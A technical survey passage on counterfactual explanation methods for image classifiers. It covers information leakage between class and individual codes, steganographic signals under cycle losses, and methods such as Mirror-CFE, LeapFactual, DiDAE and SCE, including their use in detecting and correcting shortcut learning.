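Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, had already found class information in individual codes despite a penalty that pulled them towards a normal distribution. Most numbers in the code became pure noise, while a few kept large, precise values that carried the information. Making the code smaller doesn't reliably remove class information either, because a continuous number can in principle store unlimited information, though the decoder can extract only some of it. (The same is true of the eight numbers in a class-associated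 code.) Gabbay and Hoshen instead add noise of a fixed strength to every number in the individual code and penalise large values. The model can't reduce the noise, so any detail it stores there adds to the penalty. It also learns one class code for all images of a class, so the individual code alone has to account for the differences between them.

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Open-Ended Content-Style Recombination Via Leakage Filtering*, take another route. They accept that some class information may remain in the individual code and train the decoder not to use it. Their method has two rules:

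- If two images belong to the same class, combining the class code of the first with the individual code of the second should reproduce the second image exactly. Any difference suggests that individual features have leaked into the class code.
- If they belong to different classes, the class code of the combined image should resemble that of the image that supplied the class code, and not that of the other. Otherwise, the decoder is using class information from the individual code.

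Ridgeway and Mozer compared leakage filtering with predictability minimisation, which, like gradient reversal, tries to remove class information from the individual code. They trained new classifiers on the digits each model generated and tested them on real digits. Leakage filtering gave better results. For predictability minimisation, they also probed the individual code and found that the digit became harder to recover as they increased the penalty's weight, but with too much weight the model could no longer generate good images.

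The losses in class association embedding resemble leakage filtering, because the discriminator receives the swapped image but not the individual code. A decoder that doesn't use leaked class information works as well against the discriminator as an encoder that removes it. Successful swaps are therefore evidence about the decoder, and the individual code might still contain class information.

Bach and colleagues also trained several methods designed to keep the class out of the individual code, including one by Gabbay and Hoshen and one by Ridgeway and Mozer. Linear probes recovered the class from that code 15% to 50% of the time across digits and photographs. These methods are closer to class association embedding than F-CS-WAE is, and the results suggest that explicit training reduces leakage considerably but often leaves some. Each configuration was trained only once.

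### Signals hidden by the cycle loss

Class association embedding also has a cycle loss, which requires that swapping the codes back restores the original image. This loss can lead a model to hide information where people can't see it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports this in a model that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the photograph rebuilt from that map had all the dots in the right places.

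A map contains less information than a photograph, and many photographs fit the same map, so the visible map alone was not enough to restore the dots. The model had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, which became visible when Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied little between neighbouring pixels, had hardly any effect, so most of the information was in the fine pattern rather than the visible map.

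Chu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack in which both networks cooperate. One network learns to make tiny changes that cause the other to generate a particular photograph, and the other becomes more sensitive to such changes. Starting from almost any map, the researchers could find an invisible change that produced whatever photograph they wanted, and the necessary change shrank as training went on.

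Healthy and diseased scans have the same imbalance. Xia, Chartsias and Tsaftaris (2020), in *Pseudo-healthy synthesis with pathology disentanglement and adversarial learning*, point out that many diseased brains, with lesions in different places, correspond to the same healthy one. A model trained with a cycle loss must then either encode the lesion's details imperceptibly in the healthy image or make them up when it reconstructs the diseased one. In one of their examples, the reconstructed stroke lesion had a different shape and location. Their model avoids the problem by storing the lesion's outline in a separate map, which it uses to rebuild the diseased scan.

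Class association embedding has no such map. To rebuild a scan with CNV from its normal-looking version, the decoder receives the original eight numbers and an individual code that the encoder extracts from the normal-looking image. Eight numbers can hardly describe the lesion's exact outline, so much of that information probably has to come from the image. Visible anatomy may supply some of it by limiting where the fluid could lie, but a hidden pattern would specify the outline more precisely. An outline of 100 points, at 16 bits each, takes 1,600 bits. A greyscale image of this size has 65,536 pixels, so changing each by at most one brightness level could store about 40 times that many bits.

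The loss on the individual code doesn't prevent this, because even if the decoder left out the visible signs of disease, the encoder could recover them from a hidden pattern. The realism head might learn to detect the pattern, but the discriminators in the model that Chu and colleagues studied didn't prevent one.

A swap could then seem to remove all the class information even though the individual code still described the lesion. A doctor would see a healthy retina, and the target classifier might classify it as healthy. The lesion would appear to be the only difference from the original, because a change of one brightness level is invisible beside it. The hidden pattern might also affect the target classifier directly, and then the visible change would not fully explain the new classification.

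Preventing this is difficult. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) describes attempts to disrupt the hidden signal by altering the generated faces before the model converted them back. Flipping, rotating, scaling and recolouring them didn't work, because the model could still hide the information. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the faces then lacked fine detail.

### A test for class association embedding

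The most direct test is to encode the 32,000 retinal training scans with $E_s$, train a classifier to predict the class from these individual codes alone, and evaluate it on the 1,000 test scans, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. A small convolutional network should be tried as well as a linear classifier, because a lesion can appear anywhere in the code's 64 by 64 grid. The test scans must be new because a linear classifier with a million inputs could memorise the labels of its training scans. Xie and colleagues classified scans from the class-associated code but report no such test of the individual code, and apparently nobody else has published one.

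A score near 25% would be strong evidence of a clean split. A much higher score would need a closer look, because the probe might be using something harmless. If most diseased eyes belong to older patients, for example, ordinary signs of age would help predict the class. Training the same probe on the target classifier's predictions, particularly where they differ from the labels, would show whether the leftover information relates to the classifier or only to the data.

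One could test whether leftover class information affects the target classifier's decisions by decoding the same class-associated code with individual codes from normal and from diseased eyes, then comparing the classifier's probabilities. In a similar test in 2023, Xie and colleagues combined each class-associated code with ten individual codes from other test scans, and the classifier gave the intended answer 94.31% of the time. But they don't separate the results by the class of the eye that supplied the individual code, and some of those eyes presumably had the intended class already. If a quarter did, and the classifier gave the intended answer for all of their images, the rate for the rest would be 92.4%.

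With four classes, a failed swap can be assigned any of three wrong classes, one of which is the class of the scan that supplied the individual code. If far more than a third of failures were assigned that class, leakage would be the likely cause.

Detecting a hidden signal requires a separate test, which could follow the one by Chu and colleagues. The test would add faint noise to a swapped scan before encoding it again and swapping back. If the lesion returns to its exact place without the noise but not with it, the normal-looking scan contained hidden information about the lesion. The test should also add the same noise to unswapped scans as a control, in case the encoder is simply sensitive to noise.

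## Can the code be built from the classifier's own features?

Apart from ICAM's attribute code, the codes described so far come from encoders outside the target classifier. But the classifier contains an encoder too. In a typical network, all the layers except the last turn the image into a list of numbers called the feature vector $z$, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. An explainer that edits $z$ therefore starts from numbers the classifier uses.

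Changing only a classifier's last layer can change which counterfactual is right. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) kept the features of pretrained encoders fixed and varied only the linear layer on top. The counterfactuals changed, although accuracy stayed about the same. A code learned only from images and labels can't capture this difference between classifiers.

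### The decision boundary as a mirror

Mirror-CFE, the method introduced in *Looking in the mirror*, reads the boundary between two classes directly from the last layer. Let $w_s$ and $b_s$ be the weights and constant for the source class, which the classifier chose, and $w_t$ and $b_t$ those for the target class. The margin is the target's score minus the source's:

$$m(z)=w^\top z+b,\qquad w=w_t-w_s,\quad b=b_t-b_s$$

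The points with a margin of zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the feature space. Mirror-CFE treats it as a mirror and moves the image's feature vector $z_s$ straight through it:

$$z(k)=z_s-2k\,\frac{m(z_s)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,\qquad 0\le k\le 1$$

At $k=0.5$ the vector reaches the nearest point on the mirror. At $k=1$ it reaches its reflection, where the two classes have exchanged probabilities. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the length of $w$ only once, which is exact only if that length is 1.)

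In an invented example, a classifier has two features. A scan with CNV has $z_s=(2,1)$, and the boundary with "normal" has $w=(-2,1)$ and $b=0$. The margin is −2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −3, and the squared length of $w$ is 5.

| $k$ | Feature vector | Margin | Probability of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | (1.4, 1.3) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | (0.8, 1.6) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | (0.56, 1.72) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
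| 1 | (−0.4, 2.2) | 3 | 0.95 |

This calculation needs no reference image or search. With more than two classes, however, some of the probability may shift to a third class, so Mirror-CFE searches numerically for a feature vector that swaps the two scores and leaves the others unchanged.

The last row of the example has a feature of −0.4, which no image could produce in the ResNets used in the experiments, because their final features are averages of values that can't be negative. A reflection may therefore be a point that no image can produce. On a t-SNE map, the reflected points fell inside the clusters of their target classes, but such maps distort distances too much to show whether images could produce those points.

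### Turning features back into an image

The classifier's own layers, $F$, serve as the encoder and stay frozen, while a decoder $G$ turns the requested features $z(k)$ into an image. As in class association embedding, the training loss penalises reconstruction errors, unrealistic images and wrong classes. It also includes the term $\lVert z(k)-F(G(z(k)))\rVert$, which penalises any difference between the requested features and those $F$ extracts from the generated image.

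Many methods also penalise the distance between the new picture and the original. When Mirror-CFE's developers tried this, the decoder left the image looking the same and added invisible noise that flipped the class. They replaced the penalty with a triangulation loss, which keeps distances between pictures roughly in proportion to distances between features:

$$\frac{\lvert x_k-x_t\rvert}{\lvert x_s-x_k\rvert}\approx\frac{\lVert z_k-z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_s-z_k\rVert}$$

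Here $x_s$ is the original image, $x_k$ the new picture and $x_t$ a real image of the target class. If the new features are twice as far from the target's features as from the original's, the new picture should also be twice as far from the target image as from the original, to within 20%. On pictures of clothing, leaving this loss out changed the scores very little.

The decoder worked well on small greyscale pictures, but larger ones came out blurred because the last layer doesn't keep fine detail. Mirror-CFE therefore also gives the decoder the original image's features from earlier layers. An editing module adjusts them to fit $z(k)$, and a mask based on coarse saliency maps limits where the adjustments apply. On faces, passing the early features through unedited flipped 3% of decisions. Editing them without the mask flipped 78%, and the full design flipped 94%.

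The table compares the first counterfactual on each path with the results of C3LT, an earlier method that learns how to move through a generator's latent space. The blur is meant to destroy invisible patterns. FID scores can't be compared between columns.

| | Digits | Clothing | Blood cells | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-CFE: decisions flipped | 100% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Mirror-CFE: target class after blurring | 99% | 99% | 99% | 87% |
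| Mirror-CFE: FID | 3.25 | 2.80 | 86.0 | 8.78 |
| C3LT: decisions flipped | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| C3LT: target class after blurring | 79% | 87% | 99% | 81% |
| C3LT: FID | 8.95 | 11.6 | 96.0 | 35.3 |

Mirror-CFE's pictures were more realistic and mostly did better on the blurring test. But the paper describes several of its first counterfactuals as adversarial, including a blood cell and two of the three clothing examples. In these examples, visible changes appeared only as $k$ rose towards 1. Blurring is evidently a weak test for adversarial changes, since 99% of the pictures in both collections kept their new class after blurring.

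Mirror-CFE can also explain mistakes, because it starts from the class the classifier predicted. In one example, the classifier labelled a handwritten 4 as a 9. At about $k=0.8$, the top of the digit bent upwards and the classifier's confidence in "4" rose sharply.

### LeapFactual: removing the class from an existing code

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes the code of an ordinary generative model, rather than the classifier's internal features, and removes whatever relates to the classifier's predicted label. According to the paper, class information and residual information (everything else about the image) mix in such codes because the model learns without classes and fills its latent space densely with codes of every kind. A step in any direction may therefore change both a digit's identity and its handwriting style.

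A conditional generative model receives the class as a separate input, so its code needs to hold only the remaining information. Changing the class input produces a counterfactual but no path between the classes. This approach also usually requires training a new generative model for each classifier.

LeapFactual connects the two kinds of code by flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity that carries points from one distribution to another. Let $z_1$ be the ordinary code of an image that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $z_0$ a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. Training picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1, takes the point $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\,z_1$ on the line between them, and minimises

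$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(t,z_t,c)-(z_1-z_0)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the network's predicted velocity. Making a counterfactual then takes two steps:

1. Lift the image's code by following the flow backwards from $t=1$ to $t=0$, with the current class as $c$. This removes the class information.
2. Land it by following the flow forwards with the target class as $c$. This adds the new class information.

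Lifting removes the class because the flows for all classes start from the same bell-shaped distribution. If the network learns every flow perfectly, $z_0$ has the same distribution for each class and so contains no information about the class. Bach and colleagues reduced leakage in a similar way, by separately matching each class's individual codes to the bell curve. Cao and colleagues prove that an ideal flow removes exactly the class information. But this doesn't guarantee that a given $z_0$ represents the same handwriting style in every class, so a slanted 4 might share its $z_0$ with an upright 9.

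A full lift and landing replaces all the class information. For a smaller change, LeapFactual moves only part of the way at a time, for example a tenth, until the classifier's prediction changes. On handwritten digits, 98.7% of these counterfactuals reached the requested class, compared with 94.2% for a conditional model and 82.8% for a gradient search. The average relative error in stroke thickness was 0.081, compared with 0.086 and 0.172 for the other two methods respectively, so LeapFactual largely preserved the handwriting.

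Cao and colleagues also offer a "reliable" variant that continues past the classifier's boundary by making the landing step slightly larger than the lifting step. They tested it on photographs of galaxies with a weak classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, and a strong one, trained on all of it. The weak classifier assigned the intended class to 98.2% of the standard counterfactuals, but the strong one did so for only 47.4%. After 25 extra steps with the reliable variant, the figures were 96.1% and 81.7%. Adding the standard counterfactuals to the weak classifier's training set lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%.

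The reliable variant is therefore better for showing what a kind of galaxy looks like. The standard variant is better for explaining the weak classifier, because it shows pictures that this classifier accepts but a better classifier often rejects. A user who sees only the reliable variant would miss those errors.

LeapFactual needs only the classifier's answers, so in principle it can explain the judgements of human annotators. Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, as a stand-in for annotators and had it label faces as smiling or not. With 20 partial steps, 99.3% of the edits changed CLIP's answer. Relying only on answers is also a weakness, because two classifiers that agree on every training image, such as the earlier colour and shape classifiers, would get the same flow. Only the point at which the edit stops could differ.

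### Disentangled diffusion autoencoders

A reflection across the mirror usually changes many features at once. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) instead changes one component at a time. Its method, DiDAE, uses the features of a frozen foundation model, a large model trained on broad data whose features serve many tasks. It writes each feature vector as a sum of directions $v_j$ from a dictionary. If labels for attributes such as hair colour exist, DiDAE rotates the feature space to line up with them. If not, it uses the directions in which the features vary most.

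For a linear classifier on these features with weights $w$ and no constant term, the edit along direction $v_j$ is

$$z'=z-\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_j}\,v_j,$$

which reverses the sign of the classifier's score. In the two-feature example above, changing only the first feature gives (−1, 1) and changing only the second gives (2, 7). Both have a margin of 3, the same as the reflection. A user can compare the resulting pictures and see two separate ways to reach the same decision, perhaps a missing haemorrhage and a missing camera rim. But if the classifier hardly uses a direction, $w^\top v_j$ is close to zero and the step becomes enormous, which probably takes the features beyond anything the decoder has learned to draw.

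The decoder is a diffusion model that takes the edited features and a noise pattern. The noise pattern comes from running the diffusion process backwards on the original image, and it preserves details such as the background. DiDAE is fast because it needs no gradient search. The table gives the number of counterfactuals per second on one graphics card, and the percentage that flip both the classifier and a second network trained from scratch to imitate it. SCE is a gradient-based method that also looks for several different edits to each image.

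| Classifier | DiDAE: flips | DiDAE: speed | FastDiME: flips | FastDiME: speed | SCE: flips | SCE: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, ResNet-18 | 17.5% | 64 | 6.5% | 3 | 36.0% | 0.02 |
| Squares, foundation features | 22.5% | 64 | 5.0% | 3 | – | – |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 42.0% | 12 | 12.0% | 1.25 | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| Blond hair, foundation features | 49.0% | 12 | 11.5% | 1.25 | – | – |

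DiDAE stays fast as the number of directions grows, since each extra direction requires only one more decoding. But in every test, fewer than half of its edits succeeded. Bender and Morik attribute its worse performance than SCE partly to detail lost in the backwards diffusion and partly to edits that leave the range the decoder learned. They tested only faces and artificial pictures of squares, and for the squares they trained a special foundation model to predict the four quantities that generated each picture. The results therefore don't show how well the dictionary would separate features in retinal scans.

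The speed is still useful for correcting classifiers. In the training pictures of squares, the brightness of the background matched the class 98% of the time. If an edit changed only the background, the method added the new picture to the training set with its old label. Retraining on these pictures raised accuracy, averaged over all combinations of class and background, from 51.1% to 91.9%. For classifying blond hair, where the shortcut was gender, accuracy rose only from 74.3% to 78.3%.

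When DiDAE explains a linear classifier on the foundation features, it edits the same features that the classifier uses. For a separate network such as the ResNet-18, DiDAE first fits a linear classifier on the foundation features to imitate the network, then edits the features according to the imitation's weights. If the ResNet relies on a texture that the foundation features don't capture, the imitation can't include it.

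### Models that explain their own decisions

Other designs remove the gap between classifier and generator by making them one model. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a VAE that classifies images by their latent codes. Each class has a bell-shaped distribution of codes centred on a prototype, and the model chooses the class whose distribution best fits the image's code. The encoder needs a class as input, so for a new image the model starts with a guess and alternates between encoding and classifying.

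If all the clouds have the same shape, the boundary between two classes is again a hyperplane, and a formula gives the counterfactual code directly:

$$z_\delta=z+\frac{\delta-w^\top z-b}{w^\top \bar w}\,\bar w$$

The user chooses a probability $p$ for the target class, and $\delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the margin that produces it. Setting the direction $\bar w$ to $w$ gives the shortest path, and with $\delta=-m(z)$ the result is Mirror-CFE's reflection. The direction can also point toward the other class's prototype, which shows what the model represents as typical of that class.

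The prototypes pointed to a possible bias. For a classifier of smiles, both prototypes looked like women, and accuracy was slightly lower for men (89.9%) than for women (91.1%). On easy tasks, the transparent GdVAE was about as accurate as a comparable black-box model, with both at 96.7% for gender and 99.0% against 99.3% for digits. The gap was wider on small colour photographs in ten classes, where GdVAE reached 65.1% against 69.0%.

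*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes C-VCE, a method that puts a concept bottleneck in the middle of a diffusion model's denoising network. This layer predicts a probability for each of a list of named attributes, such as "smiling" or "young". To make a counterfactual, a user overrides one of these values. The model then adds noise to the image and removes it under the new value, while a mask keeps most of the picture close to the original.

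C-VCE flipped 97.9% of smile decisions, slightly fewer than the 99.8% flipped by L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method, but it changed pixels 31% less on average. An external classifier judged the flips and also supplied the gradients for the mask, so these figures don't show that the concept layer explains its own decisions. The layer also isn't a strict bottleneck, because the decoder receives other features that bypass it.

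Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, which hardly occur together in the training data. L-DVCE flipped the beard classifier's decision 74.8% of the time, though often with visible artefacts, while C-VCE flipped it only 1.3% of the time. Oueslati and colleagues count this low rate in C-VCE's favour, because its edits stay close to the data. But the classifier evidently does respond to something beard-like on a woman's face, and C-VCE can't show that, so building the concepts into the generator has not removed the generator bias that Wäldchen and colleagues described.

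Like ICAM, both GdVAE and C-VCE replace the classifier instead of explaining an existing one.

### What the last layer leaves out

Of the methods that explain an existing classifier, Mirror-CFE has the strongest claim to faithfulness because its decision boundary is exact. But the boundary describes only the classifier's final step, a weighted sum of features. It doesn't describe how the dozens of earlier layers in a ResNet-50 turn pixels into those features. If a feature responds to both haemorrhages and dark rims, the formula correctly shows that the feature's value must fall, but not which of the two the classifier found in the photograph.

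The shortest path also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose a network multiplies its second feature by ten and divides that feature's weight by ten, which leaves its output the same for every image. In the earlier example, the features become (2, 10) and the weights (−2, 0.1). The reflection, converted back to the old units, is now about (−0.99, 1.01) instead of (−0.4, 2.2), so nearly all of the change is in the first feature. GdVAE offers a direction that avoids this by multiplying each weight by the variance of its feature, and Mirror-CFE could use the same scaling.

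The decoder then has to fill in whatever the features don't contain. A ResNet-50 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image of a face, or 150,528 numbers, to 2,048 features. How much an encoder keeps also depends on how it was trained. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on the frozen features of two similar encoders. SigLIP was trained only to match pictures with text, while SigLIP2 was also trained on tasks such as describing pictures and filling in hidden parts. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four resolutions tested. A reconstruction may therefore be blurred because the encoder discarded the detail, even if the decoder is good.

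Invented pixels can also appear where nothing should change. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *CLEAR* that encoding and decoding an image can alter regions unrelated to the decision. CLEAR, a later method from the same group as MaskDiME and FiRe, edits a VAE's latent code and pastes the original pixels back outside the edited area. It flipped 99.6% of decisions about smiles and ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME.

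Inside the edited area, the decoder still generates every pixel. CLEAR also weakens the part of the classifier's gradient that opposes the direction its generative model is moving in, and removes that part completely when the conflict is strong. This makes the images more natural, but it may discard what the classifier relies on whenever that is unusual in the data.

### Re-encoding the decoded image

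The feature loss in Mirror-CFE can also serve as a test. One decodes a chosen feature vector into a picture, runs the picture through the classifier and compares the resulting features with the chosen ones. If they differ, the picture doesn't show the edit that the formula describes. On digits, clothing and blood cells, the probability of the target class differed from the intended value by an average of 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The average distance between the chosen and resulting features was 0.012 to 0.085, but that distance is hard to interpret without knowing how far the edit moved the features.

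GdVAE shows that using one model for everything doesn't guarantee agreement. Haselhoff and colleagues included a similar loss in training, then requested probabilities from 5% to 95% and classified the decoded pictures. With the variance-weighted direction, the typical error was about 9 percentage points for digits and 19 for smiles. A user who asked for a face the model would rate 60% likely to be smiling could easily get one it rated 40% or 80%.

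Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A decoder trained on the feature loss can pass by adding an invisible pattern to the image, which is how the networks Chu and colleagues studied satisfied their cycle loss. Allakhverdov and colleagues compared originals and reconstructions using the features of CLIP or SigLIP2, which were not always the encoder under study. Such a pattern is less likely to work on a second encoder, but agreement with that encoder doesn't prove that the target classifier would extract the requested features.

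The test also can't detect changes that the classifier ignores, because many pictures have the same features and the decoder produces only one of them. In the earlier example, the colour classifier's features might record only colour. If the decoder then turned a red circle into a blue square instead of a blue circle, the classifier would still extract the requested features, and the picture would pass the test even though its shape had changed. Mirror-CFE's early-layer features make this less likely by supplying the circle's outline, although the editing module could still change that outline.

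A stricter version would use edits whose correct result is known. Allakhverdov and colleagues found a rotation of the feature space that corresponds to swapping red and blue in an image. Decoding the rotated features produced pictures with the colours swapped, and one can compare these with the original after swapping its colour channels directly. For class changes, where no correct picture exists, one could train several decoders on different sets of images and give them all the same edited features. Any difference between their pictures that leaves the re-encoded features unchanged must come from the decoders, not the classifier.

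## Do these methods find features known to drive a classifier?

A decoder is easiest to judge on an edit whose correct result is known, and researchers can test a whole explanation the same way. They plant a feature in the training pictures, such as a mark that appears mostly in one class, and train a classifier that comes to depend on it. They then know what a correct explanation has to show, which they can't learn from a flip rate.

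The test works only if the classifier depends on the planted feature, which can be checked simply with average group accuracy. Suppose most smiling faces in the training set carry a mark and most serious ones don't. Average group accuracy is the plain average of the accuracies in four groups (smiling or serious, with or without the mark). A classifier that uses only the mark is right about two groups and wrong about the other two, so it scores 50%. (Random guessing would also score 50%, but it would fail on ordinary pictures too.) In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) measured 51.3% for a smile classifier of this kind, so it used almost nothing but the mark. A blond-hair classifier with gender as the shortcut scored 72.7%, so it used both hair and gender. Such classifiers are commonly called "Clever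 Hans" classifiers, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated cues.

### An early test with smiling faces

Asked to explain a smile classifier, early generative explainers mostly added or removed a smile. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call such answers trivial, because they are correct but reveal no faults. Their method, DiVE, searches a VAE's latent code $z$ for several changes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ at once by minimising

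$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{CF}(\epsilon_i)+\lambda\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{prox}(\epsilon_i)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{div}(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n).$$

The first term is low when the classifier gives the requested answer for the decoded picture. The second penalises large changes to the picture and the code, and the third penalises changes that point in similar directions. To avoid trivial explanations, DiVE can also estimate which numbers in the code influence the classifier most and keep them fixed, so that it must change others.

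In the accompanying benchmark, an explanation succeeds if it changes the target classifier's prediction but not that of an "oracle", a second network trained on far more faces. For a classifier of young faces, 51% of the explanations from DiVE's best version succeeded, compared with 5% for Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier GAN method. However, an adversarial pattern would also change the target's prediction and not the oracle's. Holding the most influential numbers fixed is also risky, because if the classifier relies mainly on a shortcut, those numbers may encode it.

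Rodríguez and colleagues also planted a bias by training a smile classifier on smiling men and unsmiling women. A faithful explanation of this classifier should often change a person's gender along with the smile. DiVE changed gender in 22% of its edits towards smiling and 36% of its edits away from it, compared with 10% and 7% for an unbiased classifier. The bias they measured in the biased classifier was 75% and 67%. DiVE therefore detected the bias but greatly underestimated it, and so did the two methods they compared it with.

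### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that most methods concentrate on realistic pictures and small changes, which can favour a faint mixture of unrelated pixels over one clear change. They start instead from requirements that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for expert systems. Three of these concern the content of an explanation:

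- **Fidelity:** the change should be plausible, and the classifier should respond to it strongly, not just through a local quirk.
- **Understandability:** only a few features should change at once.
- **Sufficiency:** one image should get several different counterfactuals, since a decision can have several reasons.

Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), has a mechanism for each requirement.

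1. Train a copy of the classifier that gives similar answers but responds more smoothly to small changes. Its training includes attacked and blended images.
2. Add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, and follow the copy's gradient back through the denoising to alter the image.
3. Block any change that an earlier counterfactual for the same image has already made.
4. Reset parts of the picture to their original pixels, so that only a few regions differ.
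5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the original classifier changes its answer, then start on the next counterfactual.

The tests of SCE used three kinds of image with a built-in shortcut. In the first, face photographs carry a mark like a copyright tag in the bottom right corner, and the mark correlates with smiling. In the synthetic Square dataset, also used in the DiDAE tests, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness usually matches it. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue. In the subset used here, all malignant samples come from one hospital and all benign samples from another, so differences in staining and scanners reveal the class.

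In the table, "transfer" is the percentage of class-flipping edits that also flip a retrained copy of the classifier. The dominant-feature rate is how often the edits change the feature that dominates the classifier's decisions, divided by how often that feature actually dominates, so it can exceed 100%. Diversity is 0 when two counterfactuals for one image make the same change. Gain is the percentage of the classifier's errors on unbiased images that disappear after retraining with the explainer's pictures. The target classifier is a ResNet-18 throughout.

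| Test | Method | Flips | Transfer | Dominant-feature rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 30.9 | 69.6 |
| | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Square | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
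| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 1.6 | −3.3 |
| Camelyon17 | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 33.6 | 22.0 |
| | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 8.3 | −3.8 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 8.2 | 16.3 |

ACE edits images directly, as DiME and FastDiME do. On the tissue images, DiME had the highest flip rate and the lowest gain, so the flip rate alone would have been misleading. The Square results are the clearest because the dominant feature there is the background, which was planted. SCE changed the background about as often as it should have, while DiME never changed it in its successful flips. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-18, SCE's gain on the tagged faces fell to 30.9% but was still the highest of the four methods.

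Bender, Herrmann and colleagues removed SCE's mechanisms one at a time on Square and found that the smooth copy mattered most. Without it, SCE flipped only 2% of images. Without the diffusion model, transfer fell to 41.4%, which suggests that many of the remaining flips were adversarial. However, SCE follows the smooth copy's gradients, so it is unlikely to find a fragile pattern that the original classifier uses if smoothing removes it.

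### Repairing a classifier with its counterfactuals

The gain in the table comes from counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which DiDAE's developers also used to correct classifiers. An explainer first generates counterfactuals for the training images. A teacher, who may be a person, then checks whether the feature that defines the class has changed in each one. If a face still isn't smiling but the classifier now labels it "smiling" because the tag has become bolder, the teacher rejects the new label. The counterfactual is added to the training set with the original label, "not smiling", and the classifier is retrained.

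Repairing the classifier this way also tests the explanation. An image helps remove the shortcut only if it changes the feature the classifier wrongly uses and leaves the true cause alone. Training on an invisible adversarial change would do little to stop the classifier from relying on the tag.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues compared CFKD, using SCE as its explainer, with five other ways of correcting classifiers. The table gives the average group accuracy in percent.

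| Task | Shortcut | Before | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The follicle shortcut occurs naturally in the data. In microscope images of rat ovaries, growing follicles have extra layers of cells and are usually larger than "primordial" ones, so size predicts the class without defining it. The example counterfactuals changed a follicle's size before the correction and its inner cells afterwards.

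The paper describes CFKD as disadvantaged because most of the other methods received perfect labels showing which images contained the shortcut. But CFKD also had a considerable advantage, since its teacher in these tests was a network trained on data without the shortcut. CFKD raised accuracy even when the training data had no planted correlation, so part of the gain comes from what the teacher learned in training and not from finding the shortcut. The teacher's judgements are necessary. On Square, a teacher that accepted or rejected pictures at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy, while a human teacher improved it.

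Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, reimplemented CFKD and four competing methods for a harder setting, with little data and very strong shortcuts. CFKD was the most consistently effective. Most of the others require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. An automatic tool that groups images by their saliency maps was unreliable at producing these labels when features were complex or the smaller groups had few members. Bender helped develop CFKD, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

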